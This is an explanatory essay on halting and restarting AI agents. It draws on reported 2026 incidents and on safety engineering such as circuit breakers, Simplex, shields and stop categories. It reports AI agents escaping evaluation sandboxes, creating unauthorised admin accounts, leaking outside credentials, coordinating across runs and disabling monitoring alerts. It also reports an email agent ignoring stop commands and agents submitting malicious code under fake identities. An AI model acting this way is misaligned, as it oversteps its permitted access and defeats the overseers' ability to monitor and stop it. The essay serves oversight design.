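OpenAI had deliberately run the evaluation without several of its usual protections: the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work, the standing instructions that customers' agents receive, and the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do. A classifier that blocked half of the test tasks would make a model look less capable than it is, and OpenAI might then release that model with too little protection.

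This reason doesn't explain why the evaluation lacked monitors that read a model's reasoning, because monitoring alone doesn't lower the model's score. OpenAI had concentrated those monitors on internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. The evaluation therefore had less monitoring than OpenAI used elsewhere, although it arguably needed more because it involved capable models with weakened safeguards.

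OpenAI later tested what the missing protections might have done. In preliminary experiments, its production software and instructions cut the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task to less than 1% of the original level. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Although these are the company's own results, they suggest that it could have kept some of the protections, such as the reviewer's limits on leaving the test environment, and still measured what the models could do inside it.

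### Stopping unless someone clears the alarm

After the incident, OpenAI made pausing the default response to its most severe alerts. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building software to terminate an evaluation if nobody answers the page within a short time. Its stated long-term goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

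The deadline turns doubt into a reason to stop, and some arithmetic shows why this makes sense. Suppose one severe alarm in 20 is real. Within 30 minutes, staff can clear 80% of the false alarms, and they wrongly clear 10% of the real ones. The chance that an alarm is real, given that staff have not cleared it, is

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 19%

Failing to find an innocent explanation has raised the probability that the alarm is real from 5% to 19%. Whether that justifies a pause depends on the costs. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who said the computing costs of investigating the Hugging Face breach were probably between $4 million and $15 million. Even if missing a real alarm cost only $4 million, and a pause cost $100,000 whether or not the alarm was real, pausing would be cheaper on average at any probability above 2.5%.

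The rule looks very useful when applied to 19 July. Staff would have had to pause the runs by 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. This assumes that the alert was severe enough to start the time limit.

It is less clear that the rule would have changed the decision of 27 June. The staff had traced the alert to real activity by agents, but they might still have called it false because a cybersecurity evaluation explained that activity. The rule works only if "false" means that the agents stayed within their permitted limits. If a plausible reason for breaking the limits is enough to clear an alarm, the staff could make the same mistake in under 30 minutes. Two of the triggers OpenAI is considering, attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination, should each have covered the June alert.

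A deadline for stopping also doesn't prevent a premature restart. Staff took the affected service offline on 5 July, but the evaluations were running again two days later, before anyone had recognised that agents in separate runs were working together. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on who may order a stop and who may approve a restart.

### What the rule costs

The deadline costs little when staff can clear false alarms quickly. In the example above, the company would pause 3.8 harmless runs for every 20 alarms, which would cost $380,000 at $100,000 per pause. It could reduce this cost by giving responders better logs, so they can clear more false alarms in time. Pressing them to clear alarms faster on the same evidence would be dangerous, because they would also clear more real ones.

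The monitoring behind the alarms is a separate, continuing expense. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors. If it monitored half, the 20% overhead would be 10% of the total. A spokesperson said customers would not pay for it.

Somebody also has to be awake and have the authority to halt an expensive run. Halting one can be hard for a junior engineer at three in the morning, who may be blamed if the pause was unnecessary. A rule that requires the pause relieves some of that pressure, because the engineer no longer has to prove that the danger is real.

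### Would the new monitoring have been in time?

OpenAI claimed that its new monitoring would have given more than a day's warning, and its later replay of the incident is consistent with that. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

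These figures seem to start from a fairly late escape. OpenAI's timeline puts agents on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and the first disclosure of Hugging Face's secrets at 04:38 on 11 July, more than 76 hours later. If "more than 30 hours" means close to 30, the alert would have come late on 9 July or during 10 July, when agents had already been online for almost two days. The replay may have covered only a later escape, or the monitoring may have missed the earlier access.

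Thirty hours would still have been ample time to stop the runs. But OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the breach, and it did not lead to a stop. The replay tests whether the monitor raises an alarm, not what tired or sceptical staff would do with it. OpenAI also used lessons from the incident to make the monitor in its retrospective reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour. A monitor improved this way should do well on the July recordings but might do worse on a different kind of incident.

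The September incident was the first public test on a real escape. On 20 September 2026, the model reached an outside chatbot. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish news report, gives the times from OpenAI's account.

| Time | Event | Minutes since the model got out |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The model received an answer from outside | 0 |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system raised an alert of the highest priority | 12 |
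| 10:05 | A person acknowledged the alert | 15 |
| 10:32 | Thirty minutes had passed since the alert | 42 |
| 12:34 | Somebody stopped the run by hand | 164 |

Detection and the first human response were quick, but the automatic shutdown failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. The run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. The alarm was real, so under the 30-minute rule the run should have paused about two hours earlier.

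The September case also shows a possible gap in the planned termination software. If the software acts only when nobody answers a page, it would not have stopped this run, because somebody answered within three minutes. Answering a page only confirms that a person has seen it. A safer timer would keep running until staff had cleared the alarm or confirmed that the run had stopped.

The harm in September appears to have been small, and in July a delay of two and a half hours would still have left more than a day to spare. OpenAI nevertheless paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after the September incident. It planned to restart the affected model's training from scratch. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient. The Tribune reports that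 training of the most advanced models resumed on 1 October.

The procedure also depends on the alert arriving. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened a monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) quotes the company as having no "satisfying explanation" yet. If an agent turns off the alert, the 30 minutes never start. The software that sends the alerts should therefore be outside the agents' reach, and an alarm should sound if it goes silent.

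### Who must be able to stop a system

The 30-minute rule is OpenAI's own policy, and the company can change it. Some laws go further and require that a person be able to stop an AI system.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

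The law also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output (Article 14). For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. If each caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25%.

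These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even after those dates, an ordinary coding agent will usually fall outside the high-risk category, so a company whose agent can delete a customer table may have no duty under Article 14 to provide a stop.

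The main model in the Hugging Face breach would fall outside these rules as well. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and secure their systems. But as The Next Web points out, these duties begin once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the internal model that did most of the damage. The law is therefore weakest during internal testing, when a developer may have switched off its own safeguards.

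The proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the United States addresses developers more directly. It would require them to keep the technical means to halt a system, which could have helped on 20 September, when OpenAI's automatic shutdown did not work. The requirement would have made less difference on 27 June, when staff could have stopped the evaluation but advised against it. To prevent a decision like that, a law would also have to specify which warnings require a stop and who has the authority to order one.

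## Halting every running part, and restarting

A stop order protects the customer table only if it reaches everything that can still act on the table. By the time staff notice the copying, the coding agent may have started work in several places, and much of that work would continue even if the agent were shut down.

| Running part | In the example | What a stop can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model process | The program that sends the conversation to the model and runs its commands | Little, since most stop buttons end this |
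| Sub-agents | One sub-agent compresses the copied rows for sending | They run in processes of their own |
| Queued jobs | The deletion waits in a line of database jobs | The queue starts it without the agent |
| Scheduled tasks | The agent set up a nightly tidy-up | The clock starts it, perhaps days later |
| Live credentials | A database token and an open connection | Any program that holds them can use them |
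| Copies on other machines | A second session on a build server | Staff may not know that it exists |

An opinion article in Gulf News describes the same problem with payments. If an agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so staff have to check whether it is still pending.

### Asking, ending the process, cutting access

Staff can stop the agent by asking it to stop, by ending its process, or by cutting off its credentials and network access. Asking is the weakest option because it depends on the cooperation of an agent that is already misbehaving.

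In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running an AI agent called OpenClaw on a Mac mini. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her real inbox, which was much larger. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which quotes TechCrunch's report, adds that the agent ignored the repeated stop commands she sent from her phone. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote.

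These accounts all rely on Yue's own post and screenshots, but they differ on the damage. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails, while the news reports describe actual deletions. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake," according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety*. She believes the size of the inbox triggered *compaction*, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to save space, and that her instruction to wait was lost as a result.

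Compaction could explain why the agent began deleting, but it is a poor explanation for why the agent ignored the stop commands, because those were new. A typed command is only more text for the model. The software may hold it until the current step finishes, or the model may read it and carry on with the task. An advantage of a typed command is that an agent that complies can complete or undo a partial change before it stops.

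Ending the process works regardless of how the model responds, but it leaves the sub-agents and queued jobs running. The agent may also soon restart, because many servers run software that restarts any program that ends unexpectedly, and this software may treat a deliberate kill as a crash.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous agents immediately, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates this interim advice to 20 August 2026. The NCSC warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and that staff may also have to restrict network access and cut the connection between the agent and the servers that run its model.

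Shutting off the model stops the agent's software from choosing another step, but a copying job that has already started can keep running. Blocking outside traffic stops the copying but not a queued deletion, so staff must also cancel the deletion or cut off the database access it uses.

### Credentials that outlast the agent

Revoking a credential doesn't always take effect at once. Some services check with the issuer on every request, while others accept a signed token until it expires. A token with five minutes left would last long enough to copy a customer table of 10 million rows, which takes 200 seconds at 50,000 rows a second. Many databases check a password only when a connection opens, so staff may have to close existing connections too. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests a proxy that adds the credential to each request without revealing it to the agent. Staff can then cut access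 at the proxy, and the agent has no credential to use elsewhere.

An agent may also have access that nobody gave it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, staff revoked the agents' credentials for an internal software service on 5 July, but agents had created two administrator accounts there nine days earlier. On 9 July, after staff had rebuilt the service, agents obtained new anonymous tokens for it that were valid for a year. Ending the agents' processes would not have cancelled those tokens.

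Other credentials belonged to people outside OpenAI. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials and posted them on the shared message board, where agents in later runs could pick them up. OpenAI could block its agents from using them, but only Hugging Face or the account holders could cancel them. A full stop may therefore require contacting another company.

### Stopping every run of one kind

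Staff also have to find all the affected runs. OpenAI is developing tools to identify and halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or evaluation task. Such tools would have suited the July incident, because the agents cooperated across separate runs, and after one run ended, the others still had everything it had posted. But the tools will depend on accurate records. A model version missing from the records would keep running, like the one OpenAI found on 29 July.

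The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made a smaller stop the same month. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that AISI detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent had tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, using fake identities to win approval. Isolating a machine can't withdraw what an agent has already submitted elsewhere, and it was a human maintainer who prevented the harm by refusing the code. AISI notes that it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and that the model did not escape its sandbox.

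### When the shutdown does the damage

The main objection to stopping so much at once is that it also halts work unrelated to the incident. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and agents, so shutting them all down to stop one would do more damage than the incident. It proposes instead that organisations know which credentials and network paths each agent can reach, and revoke access to one system without touching the rest. In IT Brew, DigiCert's Brian Trzupek similarly suggests dividing agents into small groups with identities that staff can revoke separately.

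Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) agree that broader shutdowns can cause more collateral disruption. In *AI Kill Switches*, a note from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they recommend looking for the least disruptive mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that will halt the incident. Staff then need to know who controls it and how to verify that it worked. But they say a broader stop may be needed if an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge.

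A narrow stop needs a correct diagnosis, so whether to try one first depends on how likely the diagnosis is to be right and how fast the harm is growing. Let q be the chance that the narrow stop works. If it fails, the company pays for the harm done before staff notice, and then for the wide stop as well. Trying the narrow stop first is cheaper on average when

C_narrow + (1 − q) × (harm per minute × minutes to notice + C_wide) < C_wide

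Suppose the narrow stop costs $1,000, the wide one costs $100,000 and always works, and staff need five minutes to see whether the narrow one has failed. If the incident does $10,000 of harm a minute, the narrow stop is worth trying first when q, the probability that it works, is above 34%. At $100,000 a minute, q has to be above about 84%. That threshold would fall to about 51% if staff could check the result in one minute, so a company that wants to use narrow stops should invest in checking them quickly.

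According to TechTarget, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require certain powerful systems to support throttling and suspension as well as shutdown, though a $500 million revenue threshold would probably limit it to major developers.

Cutting the electricity is about the widest stop available, but it may be too slow. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that US officials could not do it both quickly and lawfully. Officials would first have to locate the hardware, and data centres have backup power, which kept some running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, described by Axios, would instead build controls into AI chips so that they would not work without valid authorisation. Existing versions of these controls would need hardening against attempts to get around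 them.

### Knight Capital stops the wrong part

Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, and its attempt to fix the problem made it worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in an October 2013 order.

Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician had missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still present on the servers. When customers' orders reached the eighth server with that setting, they activated the old function, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer registered when a customer's order was complete.

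Staff could see the excess orders but couldn't find their source. In one attempt to stop the orders, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then began running the old function too. Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

Reverting to the previous version is a standard response to a bad release, and it would have worked if the new code had been at fault. Blocking orders from all eight servers would have interrupted legitimate business, but it would not have required a diagnosis. Since losses averaged about $10 million a minute, blocking the orders would have been a much better choice. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to such an incident, so its technology team searched for the cause while the system kept trading. Before the market opened,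 an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

### The stand-down drill

A company can test in advance whether its stop reaches every part. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a *stand-down drill* as an acceptance test that an agent should pass before it gets access to any system. The organisation orders the agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach anything and is no longer doing anything.

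In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes how a broadband provider can test a stop command. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a pending supplier notice and a queued account update, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then checks, without relying on the system's own dashboard, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

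In a drill for the customer table, the company could fill a dummy table with invented records and have the agent queue a copy and a deletion. The company should also record the time between the order to halt and the last action by any part of the system. This measures t_halt, the time needed to halt an action, which designers might otherwise guess.

Agents that work together should take the drill together. Homeland Security Newswire cites METR's finding that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were meant to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before and during the July attack. A drill with one agent would not show whether another agent picks up its unfinished work. Eurasia Review adds that operators in defence organisations must be able to keep essential functions going without the AI. Being able to do so would probably also make stops quicker, because staff will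 hesitate to halt a system they can't work without.

These proposals come from opinion articles. A drill can test only the parts that its designers thought to include. Even if a stop worked in all of 20 independent drills, the company could say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than 14% of the time. Drills are most informative when the stop fails, because each failure identifies a part that the stop missed.

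### Closed, open and half-open

A circuit breaker automatically restarts a connection as well as stopping it. It is *closed* while calls go through and *open* while it refuses them. After a set wait, an open breaker becomes *half-open* and lets a trial call through. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the wait begins again.

Suppose the coding agent calls an outside testing service once a second through a breaker. The breaker opens when at least 10 of the last 20 calls have failed, waits 60 seconds and then allows one trial call. If the service goes down at noon, the breaker opens about ten seconds later and allows the first trial at about 12:01:10. During an hour-long outage, the service receives about 70 calls instead of 3,600.

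One trial is weak evidence when a service has only partly recovered. The next table assumes that calls fail independently.

| Share of calls that fail | Chance that 20 calls open the breaker | Chance that one trial closes it | Chance that five successes in a row close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 1 in 100 million | 95% | 77% |
| 30% | 4.8% | 70% | 17% |
| 50% | 59% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 98% | 30% | 0.2% |

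With a single trial, a service that fails half the time would repeatedly connect and disconnect. Requiring five successes in a row mostly prevents this, but a service with 5% failures would then have to wait another minute about a quarter of the time. Engineers call this kind of gap between the conditions for tripping and resetting *hysteresis*. It also helps with danger scores. If a monitor pauses a session when the average score rises above 50 and resumes it as soon as the average falls below 50, a score that hovers around 50 will repeatedly stop and restart the agent. The monitor can avoid this by resuming only when the average falls below 35.

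A timed reset makes sense for a hung service, which often recovers without help. A wrong label on a database doesn't correct itself in 60 seconds, so a breaker that opened because of rule violations should stay open until someone has dealt with the cause. The trial must also be harmless, which for the customer table means running the agent without live credentials against a copy of the database filled with invented records.

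If 40 agents each have a breaker on the same service and all the breakers open together, the service receives 40 trial calls at once a minute later. Adding a random delay to each wait spreads the calls out. If each agent also has a breaker that opens at ten violations, the 40 agents could commit 360 violations between them without any breaker opening. A shared breaker would catch this, but a single faulty agent could then cut off the other 39. The company probably needs both individual and shared breakers, with a higher limit on the shared one.

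### Retries that keep a system down

A restart may fail even after the original fault is removed. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes failures that continue after their trigger has gone because the system's own reaction, often retries, sustains them.

Suppose a database can answer 300 queries a second, and the company's agents send 200 new ones a second, retrying each failed query up to a total of three attempts. A ten-second network fault makes every query fail, so the load rises to 600 a second. When the network recovers, the database can't keep up with 600, so (in this simplified example) all the queries time out and the agents keep retrying. The database will recover only if the total load falls below 300, which at three attempts per query means fewer than 100 new queries a second, half the normal rate.

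Bronson and colleagues therefore treat the feedback loop, not the trigger, as the root cause. Escaping it usually takes drastic action, such as a restart or a large cut in load. Chains of agents strengthen the loop. If a main agent, a sub-agent and the software around a tool each make up to three attempts, one request can turn into 27 calls.

A safety check could get stuck in the same way. An overloaded check times out and, because it fails closed, denies the action. The agent then tries another route, which adds to the check's load. Failing open would relieve the load but let unchecked actions through. A better design would report to the agent that the check gave no answer and make the agent wait longer before each new attempt.

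An open breaker helps because it blocks the retries too, but staff have to release the waiting work slowly, because the overload could start again if the agents sent it all at once. After a 60-second stop, 12,000 new queries are waiting. The database can handle 100 more queries a second than its normal load, so it needs two minutes to clear them.

### Evidence for a restart

OpenAI's restart in July 2026 shows that a repair can look complete when it isn't. Staff opened the incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had rebuilt the software service and brought it back online by 01:16 the next day. They had removed the shared credential that agents had exploited and blocked the routes to administrator access. At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. About 35 hours later, with the evaluations running again, agents reached the internet.

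Even if the three failed attempts had been independent, they would have been weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible (at 95% confidence) with a success rate of up to 63% per attempt. Agents also change their approach when one fails. The repair fixed the flaws that OpenAI knew about, but the agents found another. OpenAI had trained some of those agents while the old message board existed, and rebuilding the service could not change what the model had learned. Those agents soon created a new board by a different method.

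Before a restart, then, staff need evidence about the agents as well as about the repaired part.

| What staff should show | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Nothing is still running | Logs that the agents cannot alter record no activity under their identities since the stop |
| Old access no longer works | The old credentials fail when tested, and a search finds no unknown accounts or tokens |
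| The effects are known | Staff have listed which changes finished, which they reversed and which are pending |
| The cause is gone | The same agents, given the same task in an isolated copy, no longer attempt the action |
| The next stop will work | A new drill reaches every part that the last stop missed |

If the agents still attempt the action in the isolated copy and a gate blocks it, the company has a working safeguard but hasn't removed the cause. It might reasonably restart some work, but not work that could send out the customer table. Replaying only the alarm, as OpenAI did to test its monitoring, wouldn't show whether the agents would still attempt the action.

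Someone also has to judge the evidence. Gulf News recommends deciding, before an incident, who may approve a restart. The approver should probably be someone who isn't waiting for the stopped work, since a team with a deadline has a reason to accept a weak explanation.

The company can then bring agents back in stages, starting with a few that can only read data. A first stage without incidents shows that the system can carry the load, but it gives little evidence that a rare fault is gone. If the fault causes an average of one dangerous command per 10,000 actions, an agent that still has it has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 actions without issuing a dangerous command.

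## Safe states and backup controllers

Halting an agent can do harm even when the stop reaches every running part. Suppose the coding agent is moving the customer table to a new database and has pointed the company's website at the new copy, which holds only 6 million of the 10 million rows. If a monitor freezes everything at that moment, 4 million customers can't log in until someone repairs the database. The designers therefore have to decide in advance what the system should do after a stop order, and make sure the system will still be able to do it when the order comes.

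### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies them to a robot arm. Software has rough counterparts to these categories.

| Category | What the machine does | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | Kill the process and revoke its credentials at once |
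| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | Undo or finish the current step, then revoke the credentials |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | Pause the session and leave the credentials working |

Category 0 relies on the fewest parts, so it suits a machine whose controls may be faulty. But JVL calls it an uncontrolled stop in the manual for one of its motors, and such a stop can be slow. A heavy saw blade might spin for 40 seconds after losing power, even if its motor could have braked it in 3. Category 1 would stop the blade sooner if the motor and its controls still work.

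According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are suitable for shutdown in case of danger, but category 2 is not. By that standard, pausing an agent while its credentials still work is not an emergency stop. Wenglor describes category 1 as turning the power off after a delay. The company running the agent could likewise give the agent's software ten seconds to undo its current step and then revoke the credentials whether or not it has finished.

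### A simple controller behind a complex one

A system can hand over to a simpler controller instead of cutting power. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the *Simplex architecture*, which switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. According to Crenshaw (2008), the aim is to gain the features of the high-performance controller while keeping the safety of the high-assurance one.

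In a simple case, a fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a short check confirms that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow program with a proof of correctness sorts the original list instead. The final result is correct however bad the fast program is, provided the system limits how long that program may run.

This approach differs from having several versions of a program vote. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo explains that splitting development resources between diverse versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. Sha argues that a simple, reliable core for the critical functions matters more than the degree of diversity.

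Aircraft and spacecraft engineers call the general method *runtime assurance*. A safety mechanism monitors the system's state and intervenes when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that designers can develop this mechanism separately from the main controller, which they can then optimize for performance. This separation is useful because methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically come years or decades after the controllers.

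### When the backup must take over

A list can be sorted again, but a moving car can't repeat the last second. The backup must take over while it can still recover, and this condition sets the threshold. If a car travels at speed v, the backup takes a time t to act, and it then brakes at a rate a, the car needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², needs 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres to stop. The backup controller must take over at least that far from an obstacle. If it takes over at 20 metres, the car has 12.5 metres left after the delay and hits the obstacle at about 8.7 m/s.

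This threshold depends on what the backup can do, not on how likely the main controller is to make a mistake, so a better backup allows a later takeover. If the backup can brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls to 21.6 metres. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², it rises to 45 metres, and a system that still used 26.25 metres would take over too late.

The calculation also assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. If the main controller is accelerating at 2 m/s² during that half-second, the car needs 29.1 metres to stop. The designers have to allow for the worst thing the main controller could do before the backup takes over. For an AI agent, that might be starting another deletion.

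### Shields

A system that learns by trial and error has to try actions, including dangerous ones, to discover what they do. A *shield* is a program that restricts it to safe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposes placing the shield either before or after the learner chooses an action. A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions at each step. A *post-posed* shield replaces the learner's choice only if it is unsafe.

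The shield has to check further ahead than the next step to determine what is safe. Suppose a water tank has a capacity of 500 litres, and its inlet valve lets in up to 20 litres a minute and must stay open for five minutes once it opens. At 420 litres the tank is still within its capacity, but opening the valve could bring the level to 520. The shield must therefore block the valve from opening whenever the tank contains more than 400 litres.

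*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) formally defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that keeps the system in safe states forever, whatever the environment does. This is stricter than requiring that no harm has happened yet. For example, a half-finished migration is unsafe under this definition if the agent can neither complete it nor undo it.

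When chance plays a part, there may be no completely safe action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool for small simulated worlds. In one of them, an agent may slip into lava. The tool uses the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching the lava, and users can raise or lower the shield's threshold. In another world, an opponent chases the agent, and the shield assumes that the opponent makes the worst possible moves for the agent. The agent can then concentrate on its task instead of learning to avoid capture by trial and error.

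A shield's guarantee is only as reliable as its model of the environment, and nobody has a complete model of everything a shell command might change. *POLAR* (2026), a safeguard for agents that use tools, checks a planned sequence of tool calls against the information it has about the current state. The version its developers tested does not simulate the full resulting state. Such a check can catch known dangerous sequences but can't guarantee that the agent will always have a safe next step.

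### Changing an action as little as possible

A Simplex system replaces the main controller entirely, which can be a large change for a small problem. A *safety filter* adjusts the action instead. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes a filter that receives the main controller's desired action, passes it on unaltered if it is safe, and otherwise outputs a safe one. One common type chooses the permitted action closest to the desired one:

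u_actual = the u that minimises (u − u_desired)², subject to every safety constraint

Suppose a car's main controller commands braking at 1 m/s², but the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more to stop before an obstacle. The filter outputs 4 m/s². If the controller commands 5 m/s², the filter changes nothing.

Now suppose a lorry is following so closely that it will hit the car if the car brakes harder than 2 m/s². The car must brake at 4 m/s² or more and at 2 m/s² or less, so no permitted action exists. A program that solves the equation above will return an error, and unless the designers planned for this, the car may keep following its last command.

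There are several ways out, and they lead to different actions.

| Way out | Braking in m/s² | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give priority to the obstacle | 4 | The car stops in time, but the lorry may hit it |
| Soften both constraints equally | 3 | The car breaks both constraints by 1 |
| Soften both, with nine times the penalty for the obstacle | 3.8 | The car breaks the constraints by 0.2 and 1.8 |
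| Use a prepared fallback | Steer onto the hard shoulder | The car breaks neither, if the shoulder is free |

Softening a constraint replaces an absolute ban with a penalty for breaking it. The table uses a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. Softening ensures that the software always has an answer, but an equal compromise between the constraints may be the worst choice here because it could cause both collisions. Softening works better for limits with some margin, such as passenger comfort. Ranking the constraints avoids the equal compromise, as ranked rules do for an agent's commands, but somebody has to decide in advance which collision is worse.

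A fallback can avoid both collisions, but only if the car starts steering while it can still reach the shoulder, so the fallback has a takeover distance of its own. Avoiding the conflict would be better still, for example by slowing down earlier when a lorry is close behind. A shield that covers all the rules together does this automatically, if its model is right, because it never lets the system enter a state with no safe action. Separate filters, each designed for one rule, can lead the system into such a state.

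Testing the rules in pairs can miss a conflict among three or more of them. Suppose a car must brake at 4 m/s² or more and swerve at 4 m/s² or more, but its tyres can provide a total acceleration of only 5 m/s². Any two of these constraints can be met together, but all three can't, because braking and swerving at 4 m/s² at the same time requires √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 m/s².

The same thing can happen with written rules. Suppose a customer has asked the company to delete his record by tonight, and the coding agent must follow three rules:

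- carry out deletion requests by their deadline;
- back up any customer record before deleting it;
- never make new copies of customer data.

The agent can obey any two of the three rules but not all of them, and refusing to act breaks the first rule when the deadline passes. The company therefore needs to choose a fallback beforehand, such as locking the record and passing the request to a named employee.

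### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

A prepared safe state can do harm if the system picks it in the wrong situation. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. It stopped, then started again and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent's analysis is part of a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. The following sequence comes from that analysis, with some details from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

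| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, and reaches 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because the trapped pedestrian resists the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a second stop |
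| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

After a collision, the software could make an emergency stop or move to the outermost lane and stop there, out of the traffic. Its choice depended partly on where on the car the impact had occurred, which it estimated from the object's tracked position just before contact. At that moment, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car and chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

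The car was already in the outermost lane and should have had no reason to move, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software calculated that it had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed. Each part worked roughly as intended, but with wrong information about where the pedestrian and the lane were.

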